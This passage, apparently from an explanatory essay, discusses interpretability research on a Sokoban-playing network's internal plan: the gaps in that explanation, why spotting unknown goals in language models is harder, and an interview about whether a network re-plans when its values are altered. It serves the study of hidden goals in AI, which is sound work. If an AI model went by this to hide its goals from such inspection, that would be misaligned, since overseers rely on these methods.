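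The explanation is also incomplete. The researchers found no pattern in 21 of the 96 channels. These are among the 37 channels outside the plan, and erasing the memory of those 37 measurably harmed the network. The tidy kernels are averages, and many of the actual kernels are shifted by a square or include an extra square. Most of the work was on a single trained network, though a simple automatic labelling method gave similar results on four others.

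More important for the search for unknown goals, the researchers already knew what this network was for. They could recognise a channel that marks targets because they knew the game has targets. It is much less certain from a language model's training what its internal values might refer to, and its situations do not fit on a board where a plan can be drawn and recognised.

Rewriting a network's plan can show that the network acts on it, but an agent with a goal should also find another plan when the first becomes impossible. In AXRP's *38.3* (2024), an interview with Erik Jenner about signs of look-ahead in a chess-playing network, the interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined a position with two ways to force checkmate, one with a knight and one with a rook. He asked whether the network would switch to the rook if a researcher altered its internal values to rule out the later knight move. Jenner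 replied that there was not much on this. In Sokoban, a researcher could block the planned route inside the network and see whether the same boxes still reach their targets. The way dead ends erase part of a path suggests that they often would.
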